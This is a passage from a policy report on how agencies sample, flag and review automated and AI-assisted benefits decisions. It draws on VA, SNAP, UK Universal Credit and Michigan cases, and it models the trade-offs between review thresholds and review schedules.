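| Decision does not meet the rules on listing evidence | 160 | 8,119 | At least 7,969 |
| Letter omits findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 | At least 7,020 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | 5,654 to 7,332 |
| Survivor paid wrongly | 9 | 418 | 124 to 713 |

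At least 8,000 decisions or letters, almost all of them, thus had a legal or procedural deficiency. For instance, most decisions listed the death certificate as the only evidence, even when the system had probably used other documents. The missing favourable findings matter because such findings bind officials who look at the case later. But the evidence supported granting the benefit in most cases. WFDD's headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, goes too far, since a survivor with a badly documented grant still received the money.

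The auditors reported deliberately cautious minimums: at least 2% of decisions had errors that caused improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Their best estimate was more than twice as high, at about 5% of decisions and $6.7 million, but they considered it too variable to feature in the main text because the sample had only nine such errors. The total includes underpayments as well as overpayments. For example, some surviving spouses who needed a caregiver did not get the extra money they were owed. WFDD describes a case in which the system granted a claim even though the veteran's service-related condition was hypertension and the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition.

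The evidence problem was in all 160 sampled decisions, so anyone who checked a single decision against the law could have found it. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that runs the system, was already reviewing the quality of automated claims, but with a narrower checklist than it used for manual claims. Reviewers checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its own rules and reached the right result. They did not check whether the letter contained the favourable findings or whether the decision described the evidence properly, so they would have missed the problem even in a sample of 8,000 decisions.

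In April 2020, one VBA analyst reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The responsible service concluded that the decision and the letter together met the law, and closed the report the same month without changing anything. An agency that samples its outputs also needs someone outside the team that built the system to decide whether a reported defect is real.

VBA accepted that the checklist needed revision but said it would never match the manual one, which exists to catch variation between human officials. That is partly fair, because reading the same paragraph in 300 letters is a waste of time if the template never changes. But an omission in the template affects every survivor who gets the letter, so somebody has to check each new version against everything the law requires.

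VBA also maintained that the decisions met all legal requirements, arguing that the rules set no minimum number of favourable findings and do not say whether these belong in the decision or the letter. That argument doesn't help much with letters that only referred survivors to a generic attachment, and VBA's own staff had agreed with the auditors about those letters in May 2025.

VBA also had "significant concerns" about how the auditors had determined that hypertension claims are more prone to error. The VA Office of Inspector General replied that it had made no such finding and had only sampled those claims more heavily to test an early suspicion. The weights keep the heavier sampling from distorting the totals. VBA was right, though, that the auditors did not publish a comparison of the two groups. Given the weights, an estimate of 418 fits five payment errors among the hypertension cases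 and four among the others, which would be 6% and 5% of the two samples, too close to show a difference.

The auditors sampled only grants, so their review can't show how many eligible survivors the system failed to recognise and passed to staff, or how long those survivors waited. WFDD mentions a related federal review that found underpayment rates of up to 16% for certain burial and transport benefits, because software had rejected claims too early.

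The review also raised the question of whether the system should decide alone. The PACT Act of 2022 required VA to send Congress a plan for modernising its benefits technology, and to describe how the plan would incorporate several principles. One was that automation "should not be end-to-end", and another was that officials should continue to make the decisions that grant benefits. VA did not disclose in its 2023 plan or the 2024 supplement that software was granting some death benefits by itself. Its lawyers had advised in August 2022 that the principles were aspirational and did not prohibit automatic payment. The word "should" supports that reading, but the Act still required VA to explain how it would apply the principles, and Congress could not judge the explanation without knowing that some grants were automatic.

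By July 2026 VBA had revised the checklist and consulted its lawyers again. The VA Office of Inspector General closed those two recommendations but left open the one to fix the automation. A check of 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 had found similar errors.

The system follows fixed rules, so it may fall outside the federal definition of AI. The definition quoted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* covers machine learning "or other forms of artificial intelligence", so the part that reads scanned documents might qualify even if the rules don't. The review is still good evidence about sampling, but a language model, unlike fixed rules, can treat two similar claims differently. An agency that uses one therefore has to keep sampling the content of its letters even when the template is sound.

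### Sampling in food stamps and unemployment insurance

US benefits programmes were sampling their decisions long before they used AI. The Department of Labor has published results for unemployment payments since 1988 and added denials in 2001. Each state draws a random sample every week. The ten smallest states each investigate at least 360 payments a year and the others at least 480. Each state also investigates 150 denials of each of three types: those based on earnings, on why the person left their job, and on other conditions such as being available for work. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025) explains that the federal government uses the denial samples to find problems that affect a whole state system, so that correcting them prevents future errors.

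SNAP likewise samples households that receive benefits separately from households that a state has refused, suspended or cut off. States with at least 60,000 participating households must review 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if the state promises not to use the sample size to challenge the resulting error rate. States with 5,000 or more refusals and terminations a month must review 800 of them a year, or 680 with the same promise.

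Separate samples of denials are valuable because appeals reveal few of the wrongful ones. A benefits office that mostly approves claims would also see few denials if it sampled all its drafts together. But if 10% of one type of denial were wrong, a sample of 150 cases a year would let a state measure that rate only to within about five percentage points either way.

Investigations of denials are also weaker than those of payments. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, investigators completed about 98% of both in 2024, but they did not interview the claimant in 19% of the payment cases and in 41% to 56% of the denials, depending on the type of denial. Investigators can get information from employers and other sources. But in Michigan, staff reversed many fraud findings only after hearing from the claimant, so the samples may well understate how many denials are wrong.

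The rules exclude households under investigation for intentional violations from both SNAP quality-control samples. If a state used AI to select households for fraud investigation, each flag that led to an investigation would remove that household from the samples. The state would need a separate random sample of flagged households to find out how often the AI flagged households wrongly.

The SNAP samples also have financial consequences for states. USDA (2026) announced a national payment error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. States with error rates of 6% or more must submit a plan to correct the causes, and a recent law will require them to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027.

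A hard threshold is a poor fit for a rate estimated from a sample. APHSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026), a statement from the association of state human services agencies, cautions that the rates are sensitive and can fluctuate significantly. The association represents the states that would have to pay, but the arithmetic supports its caution. If the rate were a simple share of cases, a state with a true rate of 6% and 1,020 reviews could easily measure anything from 4.5% to 7.5%. The actual rate measures dollars, not cases, so its margin of error is different, but a state near the threshold could still owe a large sum partly by chance. States also do the first reviews themselves, so they have a growing reason to find fewer errors, which makes the federal rechecks and the ban on substitutions more important.

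An agency that already reviews such samples could, with little extra work, record which cases the AI handled and compare their error rate with that of the other cases. It should not attribute the difference to the AI, because the agency may have given the AI easier cases.

### Letting people decide a random share without AI

To find out whether AI improves decisions, an agency needs to know how officials decide comparable cases without it. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes "prospective benchmarking", in which officials decide a random share of cases in the usual way, without AI, and the agency compares the results with those of the AI-assisted process. For example, the Social Security Administration could switch off Insight, its software for checking disability decisions, in randomly chosen cases.

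Random assignment avoids the common mistake of comparing groups that chose whether to take part. Social Security tried to measure the benefit of grouping similar cases together by comparing offices that volunteered to do it with offices that refused, but any difference in results may have come from the volunteers having more enthusiastic managers. When chance decides which cases get the AI, the two groups should differ only in whether the AI was used.

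According to Engstrom and Ho, an agency could use the comparison to see whether the AI saves time or introduces bias, and whether officials with the AI are exercising judgment or just following it. The agency could also detect that the model has become outdated as claimants change, and hold a contractor to a performance standard without access to the contractor's code.

Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its AI-assisted decisions are better than unaided ones, and the true error rates are 3% with AI and 5% without. With 300 cases in each group, the two-point difference would have a margin of error of about three points, so the office could not tell which was better. It would need about 1,500 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could reach that number in a year by setting aside 125 claims a month for about one full-time reviewer to decide without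 AI.

It would also need other officials to judge both groups of decisions against the record, without knowing which group each decision came from. Counting how often the AI and the unaided officials agree would not measure accuracy, since they can agree on a wrong answer, as Michigan's investigators and software did.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) presents a statistical method for comparing decisions made by a human with AI recommendations, a human alone and AI alone. It relies on providing the AI recommendations in randomly selected cases. Bail decisions are harder to assess than the benefits office's because, if a judge orders cash bail, nobody can observe whether the person would have committed a crime if released without it. A benefits office can usually establish the right decision by checking the payslips.

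Some claimants in the human-only group will wait longer or get a worse decision than the AI would have given them, and others will get a better one. Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that the objection to disadvantaging some claimants is strongest for well-validated tools, but argue that agencies adopting AI usually don't know its effects in advance. At the benefits office, 125 claims are just over 1% of the monthly total, which seems a reasonable share to use for measuring those effects.

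Engstrom and Ho are more worried about the officials. People who have used an AI tool for years may look only for the problems it flags, even when it is switched off, so the comparison would make the AI appear more accurate than it is. Officials who fear for their jobs might take unusual care, while those enthusiastic about the AI might put in less effort. Engstrom and Ho suggest using teams and including people with substantial experience from before the AI. The second remedy works only while such people remain in the agency.

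Engstrom and Ho leave open how large the human-only group should be, how long to keep it after the AI is established and who decides to withdraw a tool that does badly. They also doubt that agencies will set one up voluntarily, since agencies have more reason to advertise successes than to look for failures, and suggest that Congress, the courts or the president could require it. The benefits office has a practical reason to keep such a group anyway, because officials who decide 125 claims a month by hand keep the skill that everyone would need if the office had to pause its AI.

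## Reviewing flagged, appealed and complained-about cases

A monthly random sample of 300 drafts contains only about nine wrong ones. To correct more errors with the same staff, the office has to use targeted review, which sends reviewers to the drafts most likely to be wrong. The office can pick drafts with a fixed rule, such as reviewing every claim from a self-employed person. It can also use a risk score from a second model that has learned from past errors, or the system's own confidence in its output. Once the letters have gone out, claimants select cases for review by appealing or complaining.

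### Moving the threshold

An office that uses scores to select drafts for review has to set a threshold, the score at which a draft goes to a person. Suppose the office scores every draft for how likely it is to be wrong and sends the 1,000 highest-scoring drafts to reviewers, and these contain 180 of the month's 300 errors. If the office lowers the threshold, reviewers see more of the errors, but they have to read more and more correct drafts to find each one. The table assumes that each check takes thirty minutes, and that checks catch 80% of wrong drafts and introduce errors into 1% of correct ones.

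| Drafts flagged | Errors among them | Share of flagged drafts that are wrong | Errors not flagged | Review hours | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 115 | 23% | 185 | 250 | 212 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 120 | 500 | 164 |
| 2,000 | 230 | 12% | 70 | 1,000 | 134 |
| 4,000 | 270 | 7% | 30 | 2,000 | 121 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 0 | 5,000 | 157 |

Reviewing the 1,000 flagged drafts leaves 164 wrong decisions, almost as few as reviewing all 10,000, and takes a tenth of the time. With 1,000 hours, the office could check 2,000 flagged drafts properly and leave 134 wrong decisions. Spending the same hours on six-minute checks of every draft would leave 247.

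Beyond a certain point, more review makes decisions worse. The 6,000 lowest-scoring drafts contain 30 errors, and reviewers would catch 24 of them but introduce errors into about 60 correct drafts.

All of this depends on how well the score identifies errors. If it were no better than chance, 1,000 flagged drafts would contain about 30 errors, and the office would still have 286 wrong decisions after review. The office can also set different thresholds for different errors. It might review denials at a lower score than grants, because a wrongful denial can leave someone without income.

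### Errors outside the flags

Reviewers who see only flagged drafts will find that 18% of them are wrong. A manager who took this for the system's error rate would overestimate it six times over, because the score picked those drafts for looking doubtful. Dividing the 180 errors by all 10,000 drafts gives 1.8%, which is too low because it treats 9,000 unopened drafts as correct. Those drafts contain the other 120 errors, a rate of 1.3%. That isn't the overall rate either, since the score has already removed the worst cases. The overall rate combines the two groups in proportion to their size:

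0.10 × 18% + 0.90 × 1.33% = 3%

Reviewing flagged drafts gives the office only the first half of this sum, so it also needs to review a random sample of the unflagged drafts. A sample of 300 would contain about four errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate would then be roughly 0.4% to 3.4%, or about 30 to 300 errors among the 9,000. That range is wide, but without the sample the office would have no estimate. The four errors may also show what kind of mistake the score fails to flag.

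The blind spot can grow if the office retrains the scoring model on the results of its own reviews. Suppose reviewers have rarely checked pensioners' claims. The model then has few examples of errors in those claims, so it rates them as low risk and sends even fewer to reviewers. Reviewing randomly selected cases breaks this cycle because it supplies examples from every group.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. These advances go to people waiting for their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, officials receive a mix of high-risk requests and requests from a random control group. They see no risk rating and do not know whether the model sent them the case, so they cannot simply agree with the score.

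In 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. DWP gives this ratio but not the two rates behind it. If 3% of randomly selected requests were fraudulent, about 9% of the flagged ones would be, and the other 91% of flagged applicants would have waited for a check they didn't need. The median delay for legitimate requests was one day.

### The same threshold, different cases

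An agency that uses a system's confidence to choose cases also has to know what the confidence figure measures. In an April 2026 experiment reported in *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions, so Yorke could compare the model's answers with theirs. Yorke tested eight configurations of the model. In some, for instance, Yorke left out the worked examples, and in others asked for reasoning before the answer or named the historical period.

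The configurations matched the human labels about equally often, between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. Yorke then applied a review rule to each, flagging any output with a score below 0.99. The score came from the probabilities that the model gave to the possible topic codes. Depending on the configuration, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs. In the benefits office, that would be between 90 and 4,100 drafts a month.

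| | Standard configuration | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs that match the human label | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Outputs flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Unflagged outputs that match the human label | 83.6% | 68.7% |

With the standard configuration, the flags were useful, and about 126 mismatches would have escaped review. With step-by-step reasoning, about 370 would have escaped, and no one could have seen this problem from the accuracy figures alone.

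In the experiment, when the model reasons before it answers, the software may take the score from a point in the text before the final label, so the score may not measure confidence in that label. Yorke therefore does not conclude that reasoning makes models overconfident. An agency could easily take the score from the wrong point when it builds its own review rule.

Another way to choose cases is to run the model several times and send a person any case on which the answers differ. In Yorke's experiment, this would have missed more than half of the standard configuration's mismatches with the human labels. All eight configurations gave the same label to 908 questions, and for 191 of these the shared label differed from the human one. The coders may have mislabelled some of the 191, and others may fit two topics. One question, about a women's refuge in financial crisis, could reasonably count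 as crime or social welfare.

Yorke tested one older model on one task and observed no reviewers, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to benefits decisions. A threshold for those decisions still needs to be checked again after any change to the model, its instructions or the format of its answers. The benefits office could plot the daily share of flagged drafts on a control chart, which would show a sudden fall from 10% to 1% on the first day. It would also need to check a fresh sample of unflagged drafts, since the share can stay at 10% while the system flags the wrong cases.

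### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

DWP's largest targeted check is Targeted Case Review, which it began in 2022 to find errors in Universal Credit claims already in payment. DWP is now testing a machine learning model to help choose which claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Until now it has chosen some claims using simpler rules based on signs of error, and others at random.

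In the benefits office, a flag means that an official reads a draft, but selection for Targeted Case Review makes demands on the claimant. The claimant has two weeks to send evidence and may lose payments for missing the deadline, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. An interview follows, which *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023) puts at around 90 minutes.

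DWP's main assurance about the model is that its staff will always decide selected cases. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said that the trial would operate under existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. DWP also says that Targeted Case Review has saved £1.7 billion. A human decision protects claimants from losing money because of the model's output alone, but they still have to go through the review, and it does nothing for people the model does not select.

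The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors, so many people go through a stressful process for nothing. IBTimes UK attributes the figure to the group's research, but it also matches DWP's own data. *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (DWP, 2025) reports 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600 found something wrong, including underpayments, and about 906,000 found no error.

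The share fell as the programme grew, from 32% of 24,180 reviews in 2022–23 to 20% of 923,630 in 2024–25. Lowering the threshold in the benefits office also reduces the share, because each extra batch of cases contains fewer errors. But Universal Credit overpayments were also falling by the end of this period, and DWP had brought in thousands of new reviewers, so the programme's growth may not be the only cause.

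Whether 20% is a poor result depends on what random selection would have found. DWP found errors in 24% of the Universal Credit claims in its random sample for 2024–25, which makes its targeting look worse than chance, but the department told the National Audit Office that the two figures are not readily comparable. The random exercise counts any payment wrong by 10p or more, while Targeted Case Review looks for larger errors. The department also said that targeting finds around 12 percentage points more error. Targeted Case Review includes some random cases, so DWP could make a fairer comparison by publishing the results for its rules, the new model and the random cases side by side, using the same definition of an error.

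Critics also worry about who gets selected. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK claimants. DWP's analysis of the advances model for 2024–25 supports this for age and nationality. The model flagged non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and above more often than the fraud confirmed by officials in those groups justified. DWP had too little data to test for a disparity by disability. Healey's reference to equality standards would be more reassuring if the department could measure disparities in the new trial.

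DWP says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. That seems reasonable for the exact signals, since fraudsters who knew them could avoid them. It is a weaker reason to withhold how often the model is right about each group, which would be of little help to a fraudster. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and raised significant questions about how the scheme can maintain fair process. The interviews are too few to show how common bad experiences are.

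Claims that nobody selects still get some scrutiny. Each year DWP reviews random samples of five or six benefits to estimate fraud and error, and in 2025–26 those benefits made up 91% of its benefit spending. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) reports that DWP overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending, down from 9.7% a year earlier, and that claimants across all benefits received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for. Officials' mistakes caused £1.2 billion of this underpayment, and the rest arose mostly because people had not told DWP about something that would have raised their payments. A model designed to detect overpayments would probably not flag most of these underpaid claimants.

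According to DWP's *Background information and methodology note*, the annual sample measures whether claimants received the correct amount, so it seems to leave out people whose claims DWP wrongly refused. It also measures the benefit as a whole, not the model. DWP could test the model with little extra work by running it on the sampled claims and counting how many of the incorrect ones it would have failed to flag.

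### Checking food assistance in Michigan

Michigan's health and human services department uses an AI tool to check staff decisions on food assistance. The tool, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, reads cases line by line before benefits are paid and flags discrepancies. Eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

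David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff can review relatively few cases by hand. The tool had read 17,500 cases in three months and flagged more than $150,000 of potential payment errors in about 1,500 of them, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. That averages about $100 for each of the 1,500 cases, but the errors were only potential. To judge the tool, outsiders would need to know how many flags staff confirmed and how many errors were in the cases it did not flag.

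Knezek said the department aims to scan every case and target those most likely to contain a payment error. It would still have to decide which errors to prioritise. He noted that households of one or two people produce the most errors, while larger households produce the most expensive ones. A tool that ranks cases by the amount of money involved would therefore direct staff to larger households and leave most errors uncorrected. Knezek also described the targets as the cases "most likely for fraud", although the federal error rate does not measure fraud. Staff who read a flag as a sign of fraud may treat a household as dishonest when a caseworker simply mistyped its rent.

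Michigan's payment error rate was nearly 10%, so federal penalties for these errors give the state a strong reason to use the tool. But the rate does not include wrongly rejected applicants, as States Newsroom notes, citing the Brookings Institution. If Michigan judges the tool by this rate, the state will learn little about eligible people it turned away.

The ACLU of Michigan, a civil rights group, has asked for records on how well the tool works. Its attorney Phil Mayer wants to know whether the tool makes more mistakes on complicated applications or those from people who speak English as a second language, and whether the state obtained federal approval. He is particularly concerned because the state has an incentive to deny benefits in error. Michigan's answer that staff make all the decisions addresses only part of his concern. A caseworker can dismiss a false flag, but one with a long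 queue and a penalty to avoid may find it easier to hold the payment.

In Michigan, a caseworker has at least decided each case that the tool doesn't flag. The federal quality-control samples also cover such cases, but only after the fact, and they estimate a rate for the state without showing what the tool missed. The department could check for missed cases by having staff fully review a random share of unflagged cases before payment.

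Other states are adopting similar tools. Axios reports in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Marketplace reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested systems to scan applications.

### Appeals and complaints

Appeals are another form of targeted review, in which claimants flag the cases. The agency spends nothing on selecting them, and claimants know things that may not be in the file. But appeals distort measured error rates, just as selecting cases by risk score does.

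Suppose the benefits office releases its drafts without review and denies 2,000 claims a month, of which 150 denials are wrong. If 10% of the wrongly denied claimants and 2% of the rightly denied claimants appeal, the office receives 52 appeals and reverses 15 decisions. The reversal rate is 29%, although only 7.5% of the denials were wrong. The other 135 wrongful denials stand, and wrongful grants produce no appeals.

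The reversal rate can even fall when appeals work better. If a simpler form raised the appeal rate to 30% among people wrongly denied and 10% among people rightly denied, the office would receive 230 appeals and reverse 45 decisions. It would correct three times as many errors as before, but the reversal rate would drop to 20%. An agency that treats a low reversal rate as proof of good decisions might wrongly conclude that its initial decisions had improved.

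A count of appeals is also hard to interpret on its own. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents, reports that requests for reconsideration rose from 194 in 2021–22 to 1,575 in 2024–25, apparently in Access to Work, a British scheme that funds workplace support for disabled people. The minister acknowledged a link to a drive to apply existing guidance more consistently. An eightfold rise calls for an inquiry, but without the number of decisions and the share that officials reversed, reviewers cannot tell whether errors became more common or people had more to lose.

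Michigan's earlier fraud system, MiDAS, provides a rare measure of how much appeals can miss. The state eventually reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. MiDAS required people to respond within 10 days of a flag, and Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused of fraud, told States Newsroom that some benefit recipients lack a computer or cannot meet tight deadlines.

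An appeal also helps less if nobody can explain the decision. Michele Gilman, a law professor, said that the only way to get a person to look at a MiDAS case was to appeal to an administrative law judge. Investigators did handle some cases, so her claim best fits the findings that the computer made alone. She considers even the judge's review meaningless because the system could not produce explanations for its findings.

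By the time appeals and lawsuits reveal a defect, it may have harmed many people. MiDAS sent out its false accusations between 2013 and 2015, and the state finalised a $20 million settlement with 3,000 people in 2024. Michigan Public reports that more than 1,000 of those accused had declared bankruptcy. Ordinary appeals are faster, but if the benefits office took five months to decide the first appeals, a fault that caused 150 wrongful denials a month would have affected 750 people by then.

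The office can still learn a lot from appeals if it records the cause of each reversal. If the faulty childcare rule caused two-thirds of the wrongful denials, about ten of the 15 monthly reversals would mention childcare costs. An official who read all 15 together would probably see the pattern, which might be missed if a different official handled each one. The office could then search for every affected household, including those that never appealed. For each reversal, it should also record whether the draft was flagged and which version of the software produced it. DWP has no distinct appeal process for its advances model, so it would similarly need to link appeals to referrals to learn whether the model's cases lead to more reversals.

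Complaints are a less reliable sign of a wrong decision than appeals, since many are about delay or rudeness. But people can complain when they have no decision to appeal, for example because an online form rejected their documents and they gave up. Such complaints may be the office's only sign of errors that stop a case before a decision is made.

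## Setting the cadence and combining arrangements

The number of people a new fault harms depends on how long it runs before someone finds and stops it. An office can estimate this harm for any review schedule:

wrong decisions between reviews = volume × error rate × interval

Suppose an update makes the benefits office's software ignore a disability supplement, so that an extra 2% of decisions are wrong. Any reviewer who opens an affected file recognises the error. The office issues 500 decisions a day, so the fault produces 10 wrong ones a day, 50 in a working week and 200 in a month of 20 working days.

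### Choosing the interval

If the office checks 300 random drafts at the end of each month, it has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one affected case. But if the fault began on the first of the month, 200 people will have received a wrong decision by then.

With the same amount of work, the office could check 75 drafts at the end of each week:

1. The chance that a sample of 75 misses the fault is 0.98⁷⁵, or 22%, so each sample has a 78% chance of including it.
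2. On average, the office therefore needs 1 / 0.78, or 1.28, weekly samples to find the fault.
3. The fault adds 50 wrong decisions a week, so the office finds it after 1.28 × 50, or about 64 wrong decisions, on average.

| Schedule | Chance that one sample includes the fault | Average wrong decisions before the office finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 drafts a month | 99.8% | 200 |
| 75 drafts a week | 78% | 64 |
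| 15 drafts a day | 26% | 38 |

The monthly figure assumes the worst starting date. If a fault starts on a random day, the average is about 133 with monthly samples and 58 with weekly ones. Weekly samples still add up to 300 drafts a month, so the office can estimate the error rate just as precisely.

Moving from weekly to daily samples helps much less. The office checks 3% of its decisions, so however often it samples, about 33 wrong decisions will go out, on average, before one turns up in a sample. To lower that number, it has to check more drafts.

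The office can also base the review interval on the harm it is willing to risk. If it will accept no more than 50 wrong decisions between reviews from a fault of this size, the interval is 50 / (500 × 0.02), or five working days. An office that makes 500 decisions a month would make only ten wrong ones in a month, so monthly review might be enough. If the decisions can cut off someone's only income, the tolerable number is smaller and the interval shorter.

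The interval should run until the office stops the fault, which can be long after the office finds it. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025), another review by the VA inspector general, describes such a case. From 5 January 2023 a new law let more survivors reclaim the cost of transporting a veteran's remains, but VA's software had no rule for passing the affected claims to staff. VA reviewed automated claims every month, but the problem first appeared in the report for March. Staff did not understand the change until VA's lawyers explained it early that month, so reviewers would probably have missed the problem in January even if they had sampled claims daily.

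VA corrected the software in August. By then about 5,600 claims needed a second look, and staff resolved the last of them in February 2024. If claims arrived at a steady pace, more than half of the 5,600 came after VA knew about the fault. In August 2022, VA staff had also identified a different fault, which left the decision on transport costs out of letters. They were still waiting for the software change in December 2024.

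In the benefits office, a repair that takes 20 working days would add 200 wrong decisions to the 64. Sampling daily instead of weekly would prevent about 26 wrong decisions, while holding the affected drafts as soon as someone finds the fault would prevent 200.

### Events that call for an extra review

When an event makes a fault more likely or suggests that one already exists, an office should check without waiting for its next scheduled sample.

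| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| Model or vendor update | A new random sample of outputs, including unflagged ones, before full release or in the first days after it |
| Change in law or policy | Cases the change affects, after a lawyer has updated the reviewers' checklist |
| New population, such as a new type of claim | A separate random sample from the new group |
| Monitoring alert | Recent cases of the kind that moved the figure |
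| Cluster of appeals or complaints | All cases with the shared feature, including those nobody appealed |

Two of these events may happen together. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from the chief scientist of Congress's audit office (GAO), describes how VA began in 2010 to presume a link between certain diseases and exposure to Agent Orange, and then had to decide 260,000 new and previously denied claims. A system trained on older decisions would have learned the wrong rule for these claims and had few correct examples to work from.

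Extra reviews also need a full checklist. VA carries out extra reviews of its automated death benefits after software changes and when staff identify a trend. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, neither kind led to any recommended improvements in the year when nearly every automated grant had a legal or procedural deficiency.

Agencies and their critics can also disagree about what a cluster of appeals means. VA's Automated Decision Support tool gathers records for disability claims, summarises the evidence and assesses whether a claim is ready for an official to decide. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by a newsroom at Arizona State University, reports that higher-level reviewers sent back 23% of the decisions they saw in fiscal year 2021, just before the tool's launch, and 35% by 2026. In one 2025 case,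 over an asthma claim that VA had denied without an examination, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's service records.

VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors, and attributes the rise in the number of errors to a fourfold increase in these appeals. More appeals can explain a higher number of errors, but they do not by themselves explain a higher share. The share may have risen for other reasons, such as veterans with stronger cases becoming more likely to appeal. VA's figures do not separate automated errors from human ones.

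VA could investigate by comparing random samples of claims for the same conditions, some handled with the tool and some without, including claims that nobody appealed. VA doesn't need to be certain of the tool's role before ordering this review. It plans to use the tool on 90% of claims by the end of 2027, which would also extend the tool to new populations.

### Tightening and relaxing review

Factories adjust the amount of inspection to recent results. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch of goods and rejects the whole batch if the sample has too many defects. *MIL-STD-105E*, a US military standard, sets rules for switching between three levels of inspection, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* summarises:

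- Inspectors move from normal to tightened inspection if they reject two of five consecutive batches.
- They return to normal after accepting five batches in a row.
- They may move from normal to reduced inspection after ten good batches in a row, and go back to normal after one bad one.
- If five consecutive batches remain on tightened inspection, they stop the process.

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard, has similar rules, and ISO says it can also apply to records and administrative procedures. The benefits office could treat each week's 2,500 drafts as a batch and fail the batch if a sample of 75 contains five or more wrong drafts.

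At the usual error rate of 3%, the office would fail about 8% of weeks by chance. The supplement fault raises the error rate to 5%, and the office would then fail 32% of weeks. After five weeks the fault would have caused 250 extra wrong decisions, but the chance of at least two failed weeks would be only 51%. A reviewer who recognises the fault will usually see it in the first or second week. The office should therefore tighten review as soon as reviewers find a shared cause, and use the count to detect a general decline that has no single cause.

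The factory rules need other changes because they serve a different purpose. ISO's standard is meant to press a producer to keep average quality at an agreed level, while limiting the buyer's risk of accepting an occasional poor batch. The buyer tolerates some defects. In the benefits office, a week that passes at the usual error rate still contains about 75 wrong decisions about people's benefits. The office should correct every error it finds, whether or not the week passes, and look for other claimants with the same problem. One error that leaves someone without income should be enough to tighten review.

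A factory can return a rejected batch at the supplier's expense, but if the office holds 2,500 letters, claimants have to wait. It is better to hold only the drafts that might share the fault.

Relaxing review also delays the discovery of faults. If the office cut its weekly sample from 75 to 40 after ten good weeks, it would find the supplement fault after about 90 wrong decisions instead of 64. That may be acceptable for a stable system with low stakes. According to Quality Magazine, the 2026 edition of the ISO standard also adds skip-lot sampling, which leaves some batches uninspected. An agency would find that hard to justify for decisions on people's income. A software update or a change in law should also end any relaxation, since the good results came from the old version or rules.

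*MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, allows a return to normal inspection only after five batches in a row have been accepted and the cause of the problem has been corrected. The office should copy this rule, because it has about a 14% chance of passing five weekly samples in a row even if the supplement fault is still present. *MIL-STD-1916* also requires inspectors who resume after stopping acceptance to start at the tightened level.

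### Comparing and combining the arrangements

The table compares the arrangements in a normal month, with 300 wrong drafts, and shows how quickly the office would notice the supplement fault under each. Reviewers spend thirty minutes on each draft unless the table gives another time, and they catch wrong drafts and spoil correct ones at the rates assumed throughout. Random samples are drawn weekly.

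| Arrangement | Hours a month | Wrong decisions left | Wrong decisions before the office finds the new fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 300 | Depends on appeals and complaints |
| Monitoring of the daily denial rate, with narrow limits | About 20 for each alert | 300 | About 50 on average, if every error is an extra denial |
| 300 random drafts | 150 | 296 | 64 on average |
| 1,000 flagged drafts | 500 | 164 if flags hold 60% of errors | No limit if the score misses the fault |
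| 1,000 flagged and 300 random unflagged drafts | 650 | 164 if flags hold 60% of errors, 258 if they hold 20% | About 61 on average, even if the score misses the fault |
| All 2,000 denials | 1,000 | 199 | A day or so for wrongful denials, no limit for wrongful grants |
| Every draft, six minutes | 1,000 | 247 | About a day, if someone compares corrections |
| Every draft, thirty minutes | 5,000 | 157 | About a day, if someone compares corrections |

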